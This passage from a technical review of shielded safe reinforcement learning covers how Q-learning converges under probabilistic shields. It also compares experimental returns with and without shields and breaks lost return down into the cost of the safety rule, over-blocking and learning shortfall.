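When the shield rejects an action, the agent moves that action's entry towards 0 without executing it, then updates the backup action's entry with its real outcome. Rewards must not be negative, so that no permitted action has a value below 0 and a blocked action can't raise the value of a state. In the vehicle example, the entry for fast goes to 0 and s1 gets its correct value of 8.

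With negative rewards, 0 may be the highest entry in the table. This happens in one of the paper's tests, a media-streaming task where every use of the fast download setting gives a reward of -1 and nothing earns a positive reward. The theorem doesn't cover this task as described. Adding 1 to every reward would solve the problem without changing the best policy, as long as all runs have the same length.

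The zeros also delay recovery from the shield's mistakes. If the shield wrongly rejects the action slow 1,000 times in s1 and then permits it, the averaged entry for slow starts near 0. The agent then has to try slow 334 times by exploration before that entry exceeds 2, the value of retreat.

### Convergence in the three modes

In exact mode, engineers know the transition probabilities but not the rewards. They compute the permitted actions before training, so the operator is a contraction that never changes, and the task table converges with probability 1 to the best values possible under the action restrictions.

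In model-based mode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from how often each transition has occurred, and the shield uses these estimates to calculate the risk over a finite number of steps H. In model-free mode, the agent learns this risk directly, using a table for each number of remaining steps. By the convergence theorem, the task table converges to the same limit in both modes as in exact mode. The first step of the proof is that the backup policy converges to the safest possible policy. The permitted lists then become correct after a finite but random time, and from then on the task policy's update is ordinary Q-learning with a fixed operator.

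All three modes require gamma below 1, bounded non-negative rewards and the usual step-size conditions. The theorem also assumes that a finite H reveals every action whose risk reaches the step limit. The supporting lemmas also assume that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The claim about the lists also requires that no action's risk exactly equals the threshold.

The theorem fits best when the limit is the same at every step. If the limit falls during a run, the same action in the same state may be permitted at step 1 and blocked at step 10. The Q-table doesn't record the step number, so one entry would mix both cases, as in the example of the bomb whose timer the agent couldn't see.

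Visiting every state-action pair infinitely often conflicts with safe training. A rejected proposal is enough to update the task table, but only executed actions improve the risk estimates. Suppose the step limit is 0.001 and the risk table uses a constant step size of 0.1. One unlucky crash raises an action's estimated risk from 0 to 0.1, and bringing it back below the limit takes 44 harmless tries, none of which the shield permits. The backup policy could make these tries by exploring randomly, but it would also try actions that really are dangerous.

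In model-based mode, there is also a guarantee during training, but only after every state-action pair has been visited a very large number of times. The required number of visits per pair grows with (H / ε)² × the number of states, where ε is the permitted estimation error. For the media-streaming task, which has only 20 states, the paper's values of H = 5 and ε = 0.0005 give two billion visits per pair, before constants and a logarithmic factor. The guarantee also requires the shield to subtract ε from each step limit. If this margin never shrinks, Q-learning converges to the best policy for the stricter limits.

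The model-based shield can also estimate risk from simulated runs, which gives the wrong answer with a small probability δ. If this error persists, the final table is within δ × R / (1 − gamma)² of the correct one, where R is the largest reward. With δ at 0.0001 and R at 1, this bound is 0.04 when gamma is 0.95. When gamma is 0.99, the bound is 1, the highest possible return in several of the tests.

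### Which policies the optimum covers

The limiting policy is the best among those that, in every state, use only actions whose lowest achievable risk is below the per-action threshold. These policies may depend on the automaton's memory but not on the risk already taken. The limiting policy's value is therefore V_shield for that threshold, which can be lower than the best return achievable within the total risk limit.

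In the vehicle example with v = 0.05, choosing fast is too risky even if the whole limit is allocated to a single step, so the best permitted return is 7.5. The budget method achieves 7.8.

A state may also have no permitted action. In one test, an agent crosses a grid between cells of lava, and 4% of its moves go in a random direction. Dividing v = 0.05 equally over 400 steps allows a risk of 0.000125 per step. Next to the lava, every action has a risk of at least 0.008, so the shield blocks them all and the table values the cell at 0. This value is too low, because the backup policy could still move the agent away, and the agent might then reach the goal.

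Goodall and Belardinelli found equal shares too conservative for their experiments, so they keep a running budget and subtract only the risk of an immediate violation at each step. This permits more actions but can miss delayed risks. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and an action leads, with probability 0.049, to a state where a crash is certain one step later. The immediate risk is 0, so the budget stays at 0.05. If the agent avoids that state, it can take the same risk again, and the total probability of a crash over both attempts is about 0.096.

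### Results with known and learned dynamics

The table compares the three modes with unshielded Q-learning. Each cell gives the return, then the share of runs without a violation, averaged over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs. In the bomb grid, an agent that touches a bomb must reach a medic cell and stay there briefly, all within ten steps.

| Task | Required safety | Exact | Model-free | Model-based | No shield |
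|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 / 0.951 | −21.7 / 0.961 | −22.9 / 0.985 | −0.02 / 0 |
| Lava crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.997 / 0.998 | 0.303 / 0.368 |
| Bomb grid | 0.99 | 26.3 / 0.997 | 26.5 / 0.979 | 23.2 / 0.996 | 32.7 / 0 |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 / 0.997 | 0.912 / 0.894 | 0.063 / 0.984 | 0.989 / 0.396 |

Learning the shield made little difference in the lava crossing but a large one in Pacman, which has 8,124 states. With known dynamics, the agent almost always collected the food and avoided the ghost. The model-free version broke the rule about ten times as often as allowed. The model-based version nearly met that limit but rarely collected the food. Since V_shield should be the same in all three modes, these differences come from limited training time.

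A learned shield was not always the best choice. In a smaller coloured grid, Q-learning with a fixed penalty for violations earned a reward of 1.000 and was safe in 99.8% of runs. The model-free version of the shield earned 0.911, and the model-based version earned 0.706.

Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact mode with the budget method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. The budget method got less reward in all four tasks in the table, for example 19.0 against 26.3 in the bomb grid. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to its larger set of actions, which is harder to optimise over. So the budget method has the higher V_shield in theory, but its learning shortfall can outweigh that advantage. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the listed settings start the budget method at a risk of 0.01, while media streaming allows 0.04.

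### Exploring beyond the shield

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. It runs Q-learning and counts transitions. Every 1,000 episodes, a program uses the counts to update an interval for each transition probability, then computes a new shield from the intervals. The shield permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with probability at least 0.95, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. If no action meets this threshold, the shield permits those whose worst-case probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the highest.

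Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues warn that this process need not converge to the best shield, because a cautious shield treats an action with too little data the same as one known to be risky. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores, in 5% of steps. When they restricted exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of their five environments. With unshielded exploration, however, the agent will occasionally take dangerous actions for as long as training lasts.

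If such exploration never stops, the agent tries every action infinitely often in every state it can reach, and the probability estimates converge. The shield then eventually stops changing, unless some action's risk is exactly at a threshold. Q-learning with decreasing step sizes would converge to V_shield if the maximum in its update covered only permitted actions.

If the maximum in the Q-learning update covers all actions, the table converges to the values it would reach without a shield. This follows from Langlois and Everitt's theorem, which applies because the agent sometimes executes blocked actions. The experiments used standard Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 and penalties for violations, so they don't test whether the table converges to those values.

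They do show the effect of leftover values. In three environments, the return dropped after a shield update and recovered as the agent adapted. In the antlion task, an ant has to walk around a predator. The sinkholes task has several goals among holes, and the gravity task has checkpoints near a gravity well. The next table shows how the time between updates affected the final policy. Each cell gives the return and the probability of an unsafe episode, averaged over 100 runs.

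| Episodes between updates | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 / 9.7% | 78.71 / 5.4% | −2.32 / 0% |
| 500 | −10.46 / 11.0% | 84.78 / 4.1% | 2.95 / 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.27 / 4.5% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 8.27 / 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 6.06 / 4.0% | 57.93 / 3.6% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

No interval was best in every task. In the gravity task, a shield computed from the true probabilities led to a return of 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. The adaptive shield with the standard interval was about as safe but led to less than half the return.

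Caution did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and collected most of its data there. The intervals for this route became narrow, so the route looked safer than those with little data, and the shield kept the agent on it.

The convergence theorem of *RECREG* assumes that the shield looks far enough ahead, and another task shows why it must. The agent chooses between two roads that each take 100 steps, one of which gives a higher reward but carries a small risk at every step. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road, and its return fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

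### Shields that start by permitting everything

An optimistic shield avoids the problem of missing data by permitting an action until there is evidence against it. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach without a prior model. Its method builds an automaton from the agent's past runs and treats situations with similar continuations as the same state. If an action ended badly in one situation, the shield can then block it in a similar situation where the agent has never tried it.

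The standard algorithm for learning a model of the system from data merges two situations unless the data contain a counterexample. Early in training there are few counterexamples, so it often marks safe actions as unsafe. Waga and colleagues therefore merge situations only if a long shared sequence supports the merge, and they permit actions for which they have no data. They assume that the actions of the agent and the environment fully determine the system's output.

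If the agent could observe the true states of a finite system of this kind, no merging would be necessary. New data could then only reveal more dangers, so the shield would only add blocks and would stop changing after finitely many updates. With merging, a later counterexample can separate two merged situations and remove a block, so the lists of permitted actions can grow as well as shrink.

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to stochastic environments and tested it with tabular Q-learning on slippery grids. The first shield permitted every action. After each batch of episodes, they learned a new MDP from all recorded runs and computed a new shield from it. Later shields prevented many violations, but the agent needed some early violations to learn what was dangerous.

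If the Q-table has separate rows for the shield's memory states, rebuilding the automaton also makes convergence harder, because the new automaton has new memory states and the old rows no longer apply. A table that uses only the environment's states avoids this problem, but those states must then determine which actions the shield permits.

### Safe sets that only grow

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small safe set and enlarges it. It assumes that transition probabilities depend linearly on known features of the state and action, so data from one state improve the estimates for similar states. The shield can therefore classify an action as safe in a state where the agent has never tried it. In the paper's experiment, however, each action has its own features, so data on one action don't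 improve the estimates for another.

Hashimoto and colleagues call a set safe if, from every state in it, some policy can keep the agent inside for N steps with a required probability. Their method estimates this probability, subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and removes states that fail the test until none do. Testing the resulting set on the same data would favour sets that look safe by luck, so the method uses separate data to certify it. The agent keeps the old shield until the new set passes.

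The method has an option to accept a new set only if it contains the old one. This nearly meets the simplest condition for convergence, which is that the shield eventually stops changing. The experiment uses a grid of 6,000 points, so a set of grid points that only grows can change at most 6,000 times. But each update also replaces the lists of permitted actions inside the set, and those lists can still shrink. Requiring each new list to contain the old one would make the changes stop, but it would also make any mistaken certification permanent.

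Mistakes become more likely with repeated updates. For an overall confidence of 0.95 after 20 certifications, each would need a confidence of 0.9975. The certification runs also can't use the current shield, because it depends on the other dataset and the two datasets must stay independent.

The experiment used a modified version of a standard task in which a car has to gain momentum to climb out of a valley. The shield raised the number of runs without violations from 9 to 30 out of 30 for both a deep Q-network and Sarsa. It also raised the number of runs in which the deep Q-network reached the goal at least once from 23 to 28, but lowered that number from 23 to 20 for Sarsa. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the shield blocked some of the fast movements the car needs to climb the hill.

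## How much return shields cost in experiments

Most experiments train one agent with a shield and another without, and compare their returns. The difference is not the cost of the shield, because the unshielded agent also falls short of the best return it could reach. If V_base is the return of the policy that the unshielded agent learns, then

V_base − V_learned = (V_free − V_safe) + (V_safe − V_shield) + (V_shield − V_learned) − (V_free − V_base)

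The first three brackets are the losses from the rule, from over-blocking and from the shielded agent's learning. The last bracket is the loss from the unshielded agent's learning. If this loss is large enough, the shielded agent gets a higher return even when the rule and the shield cause large losses.

Penalizing the unshielded agent for crashes makes its return even harder to interpret. In the vehicle example, a penalty of 3 per crash gives the agent a score of 7.83, which is neither V_free (8.1) nor V_safe (7.5). With a penalty of 10, the agent takes the long road and earns 7.5, the same as a shielded agent. The rule then seems not to reduce return, although it reduces it by 0.6, the difference between V_free and V_safe.

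Short experiments also favour the agent that learns faster. Suppose both agents start at a return of 0. In each episode, the shielded agent closes 1% of the gap to its limit of 7.2, while the unshielded agent closes 0.1% of the gap to its limit of 8.1. After 300 episodes, the shielded agent earns about 6.8 and the unshielded one 2.1. The unshielded agent overtakes the shielded one only after about 2,200 episodes.

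Apart from sampling error, measured returns still give some firm lower bounds:

- V_free is at least the return of any agent, shielded or not, because an unshielded agent could follow the same policy.
- V_safe is at least the return of any policy that obeys the rule.
- V_shield is at least the return of any agent that acts under that shield, whichever algorithm trained it.

### Similar returns with and without a shield

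In the water tank experiment of Alshiekh and colleagues, both Q-learning and Sarsa reached an optimal policy with and without a post-posed shield, but much sooner with it. The convergence proofs for tabular learning fit this experiment best, since the other experiments in this section use neural networks or other approximations.

If the shielded policies get as much return as the unshielded ones, all three losses are zero. This is the best experimental support for the optimistic position, but it comes from one energy-consumption function. The paper shows only learning curves and doesn't report the number of runs or whether the unshielded agents received a penalty for violations.

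They also tested a deep Q-network on Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine. The agent received only screen images, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers from the simulator. The shield made the submarine surface before the oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen and no divers. The shielded agent never broke these rules and scored about the same as the unshielded one. A good player would also surface in time, so that rule probably doesn't lower the score much. But if the unshielded agent scored far below the best possible score, the comparison could have missed a loss caused by the shield.

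When the reward has a known upper limit, the shielded agent's results are enough to bound its losses, without an unshielded agent for comparison. One task in the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues is to balance a pendulum, with a reward that cannot exceed 0. A deep Q-network with masking, which is a preemptive shield, averaged −0.07 over 30 episodes after training. The three losses together are therefore at most 0.07 on this measure. The unshielded network also averaged −0.07, and neither version broke the safety rule in those episodes.

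Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep learning method for continuous actions, with five random seeds and 100,000 steps per run. The unfiltered agent's episode ended at its first violation, so it received no later rewards. Agents trained with either filter matched or exceeded its final return. The filter that checks whether the car can stop allowed no violations, and the learned filter allowed fewer than the unfiltered agent had.

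This rule probably reduces return only slightly too, because the shortest path to the goal often avoids the obstacles anyway. Comparing methods on a fixed training budget can mislead. In the same test, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations, earned much less return than the other methods within 100,000 steps, but it caught up when Oh and colleagues trained it until it converged.

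### Higher returns with a shield

When a shielded agent gets a higher return than an unshielded one, the unshielded agent has learned a policy whose return is below its optimum by at least the difference. That difference doesn't measure how much the shield lowers the best achievable return.

In another test by Alshiekh and colleagues, a car used a deep Q-network to learn to drive clockwise around a block. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the experiment. Each step in the right direction earned a reward, and each crash brought a penalty and a restart. Driving close to the wall therefore earned nothing extra, so even a shield with a wide safety margin could reduce the return very little. The paper again shows only curves and does not report the number of runs.

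Jansen and colleagues used Q-learning for Pac-Man, but calculated the action values from three features, such as the distance to the nearest dot, instead of storing a value for each state and action. Pac-Man earned 10 points per dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 for being caught by a ghost. The table gives averages over 300 training episodes.

| Maze size | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
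|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

In the smallest maze, the shield raised the share of games won by 80 percentage points. A win is worth 1,000 points more than a loss, so this explains about 800 of the 895 points gained. In the largest maze, the ghosts caught Pac-Man in almost every game, with or without the shield. The shield looked only ten steps ahead and couldn't stop four ghosts from surrounding him. It still raised his score because he collected more dots before the ghosts caught him.

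In Jansen and colleagues' other task, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without colliding with other forklifts. The shield covered only the crossings closest to the exit. The average score was −186 with no shielded crossings, −27.6 with two and 420 with eight. Shielding more crossings blocks more actions, so for a fixed delta it can't raise V_shield. The improvement must therefore have come from learning.

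The paper gives no scores for different values of delta, so we can't tell from either task how much a stricter shield reduces return. The shields also permitted more actions whenever the agent stopped making progress, so their strictness wasn't fixed.

These experiments from 2017 and 2020 are now mainly of historical interest. Their simple unshielded agents had a lot of room for improvement, and a better learning algorithm could reduce the shield's apparent benefit.

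Oh and colleagues found a similar benefit with a newer algorithm. In their second task, the car earned rewards for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. After 150,000 steps, the agent whose filter checked whether the car could stop had a much higher return than the unfiltered agent, and a higher return than the agent whose filter used a learned safety estimate. The agent with the stopping check never broke the rule, so V_safe is at least as high as its return. The other filtered agent fell short of V_safe by at least the difference between the two filtered agents' returns, but over-blocking, a learning shortfall or violations that ended episodes early could explain this.

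The speedup in learning excludes the training needed to build the filters. Both filters relied on a fallback policy and a safety estimate that took two million training steps, 13 times the number allotted to the circle task. The violation counts cover only the later training of the task policy.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) compares PPO with and without a mask in two grid worlds, with five runs per setting. In the first, the agent must reach a goal without slipping into lava. The shield uses an absolute threshold on the risk of each action, either 0.01 or 0.001. With either threshold, the agent earned a high reward early in training and had few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava.

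The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava, and there is no penalty for steps. If it falls in with probability p and otherwise reaches the goal, its average reward is 1 − 2p. Average reward therefore depends only on p, and a long detour around the lava doesn't reduce it. If a nearly risk-free route exists, the rule barely lowers the reward in this task, and even a very strict shield can appear not to lower it at all.

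The second grid world could reveal whether the shield lowers return, because each step carries a penalty of 0.01. An opponent patrols a fixed route, but the shield is designed for the worst moves it could make. The agent may therefore wait or take a detour when there is no danger, and ten wasted steps would lower return by 0.1. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent and earned little throughout.

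### Lower returns with a shield

Some shielded agents in the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues earned less reward than the unshielded agent, though none of the shielded agents broke the safety rule. The benchmark task is to keep a drone that moves in a vertical plane hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. All the shields used the same set of safe states, and each method had ten training runs. The table gives average rewards over 30 episodes after training, with values closer to 0 being better.

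| Algorithm | No shield: reward / violation rate | Masking | Random replacement | Random replacement with penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 / 0 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 / 0.94 | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.31 |
| TD3 | −0.90 / 0.95 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.25 |

With discrete actions, masking lowered PPO's reward from −0.11 to −0.25. The unshielded policy obeyed the rule in every test episode, so the rule doesn't explain the drop. Over-blocking doesn't explain it either, because random replacement permits the same discrete actions as masking and also reached −0.11 when overrides were penalized. The masked agent therefore lost about 0.14 or more by learning a worse policy than the mask allowed. The exact size of this loss is uncertain because the agent's results varied widely, with a standard deviation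 of 0.14.

The same reasoning works for continuous actions. With masking, TD3 earned a return of −0.16 and PPO earned −0.43 under the same mask, so PPO's learning fell short by at least 0.27. Over-blocking may also have lowered returns, because the continuous mask must be a box centred on the middle of the action range and can exclude safe actions. Without a shield, both algorithms did much worse and broke the rule most of the time.

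With discrete actions and random replacement, PPO had a return of −0.13 when it credited the proposed action with the outcome and −0.42 when it credited the executed action. The shield and the algorithm were the same, so the whole difference comes from which action was credited. PPO assumes its data come from its current policy, which isn't true of actions chosen by the shield. After training, the shield still replaced 82% of actions for the agent that credited executed actions, compared with 2% for the agent that credited proposed ones. A high override rate after training can therefore indicate a faulty update, although in a Q-table it may only reflect a harmless tie.

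### Removing the shield after training

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), Carr, Jansen and colleagues trained neural-network agents that observe only part of their environment. Their shield tracks which states are possible given the agent's observations and actions so far. It permits an action only if the agent can still be certain of avoiding all bad states and eventually reaching a goal. To build the shield, engineers need to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

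The shielded agents were safe throughout training, and the shield could both speed up learning and raise the final return. Unshielded agents sometimes behaved unsafely even after training. The convergence proofs for tabular Q-learning don't apply here, and adding the shield's list of possible states to the agent's input wouldn't change that, because the list doesn't include the states' probabilities.

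Carr and colleagues explain the faster learning with an environment that has three regions. The first region is a dead end with no danger and no goal, the second always leads to the goal, and the third carries a small risk of failure. An agent that starts by choosing at random enters the second region in a third of its episodes. A shield that blocks the other two regions sends it there every time, so it gets three times as much useful experience. But if the risky region also gave the highest reward, the same shield would lower the best achievable return, and faster learning could hide this at first.

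They also removed the shield after initial training, either suddenly or gradually. This is useful if the shield is too cautious and an occasional violation would be unfortunate but not critical. Agents can learn to imitate the shield while it is phased out, and keep their better performance without it. After a sudden removal, the agent still has to learn to avoid some unsafe actions, because the shield had always blocked them.

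The same procedure can help to find the cause of a loss. If the agent's return rises when it continues training without the shield, engineers can check whether the new policy still obeys the rule. If it breaks the rule, the extra return may be part of the return that any safe policy must give up. If it obeys the rule, its return is a lower bound on V_safe, and engineers can then run the old shield alongside it without letting the shield intervene. If the shield would have blocked none of the policy's actions, the earlier loss was a learning shortfall. If it would have blocked some, over-blocking is a likely cause.

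### Separating the three losses

The same measured loss of return can have different causes. In all three versions of the vehicle example below, the unshielded agent gets a return of 8.1 and the shielded agent 7.2.

| Version | V_safe | V_shield | Cost of the rule | Cost of over-blocking | Learning shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long road pays 7; shield blocks only fast | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
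| Long road pays 7.5; shield blocks fast and the long road | 7.5 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Long road pays 7.5; shield blocks only fast; faulty update | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

In the last version, the entry for fast keeps its starting value of 10, and the shield replaces fast with slow.

In the first version, the designer has to accept the loss or relax the safety rule, for example by allowing a small risk. In the second, a more precise model of danger would recover 0.3. In the third, the shield cannot be improved, and the designer should correct the update rule.

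If V_safe and V_shield are unknown, designers can look for the source of the lost return by changing one thing at a time. If they keep the shield and change the update rule, starting values, algorithm or training length, any improvement was part of the learning shortfall. If they keep the learning algorithm and refine the shield, for example by splitting its grid cells, an improvement suggests over-blocking. But a looser shield also changes what the agent explores, so they should check whether the better policy uses actions that the old shield blocked. If neither change helps, the remaining loss is probably due to the safety rule itself.

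In a small MDP with known probabilities, it is possible to calculate each part directly:

1. Compute V_free by value iteration over all actions.
2. Compute V_safe in the same way, using only the actions that are safe according to an exact model. The states must include the safety automaton's memory and, if the rule allows some risk, a risk budget.
3. Compute V_shield using only the actions that the shield permits, with the shield's memory added to the state.
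4. Train the agent, then calculate the exact return of the policy that the system executes with the shield on, leaving out any penalties used in training.

The last step should use exact returns because sampled returns can be too noisy. In the vehicle example, the discounted return of "short, then fast" is 9 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation is 2.7, so the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 0.5. This is larger than the 0.3 loss from over-blocking or faulty learning in the table.

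Repeating the experiment with several shields and update rules would test all three positions. With an exact shield and an absolute safety rule, V_shield should equal V_safe. With coarser shields, V_shield should stay the same or fall, and a Q-learner with a sound update should still approach it. A faulty update should leave a gap that more training doesn't close. The grid worlds from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* would be convenient to start with because the software automatically generates a formal model of each environment.

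None of the experiments above reports V_free, V_safe and V_shield together. Wen and colleagues' test that rewards a robot for being diagonal to another robot comes close. The learned values matched upper limits that hold for any strategy, safe or not, so all three losses were zero, and the test can't show whether the method can distinguish them.

In Junges and colleagues' test with the exploring robot, where losses are large, the safety rule adds at most 54.2 to the lowest possible cost, and over-blocking by the first permitted set adds another 58.8. To fully separate the sources of loss, they would also need to compare the best policy in that set with policies learned under different update rules.
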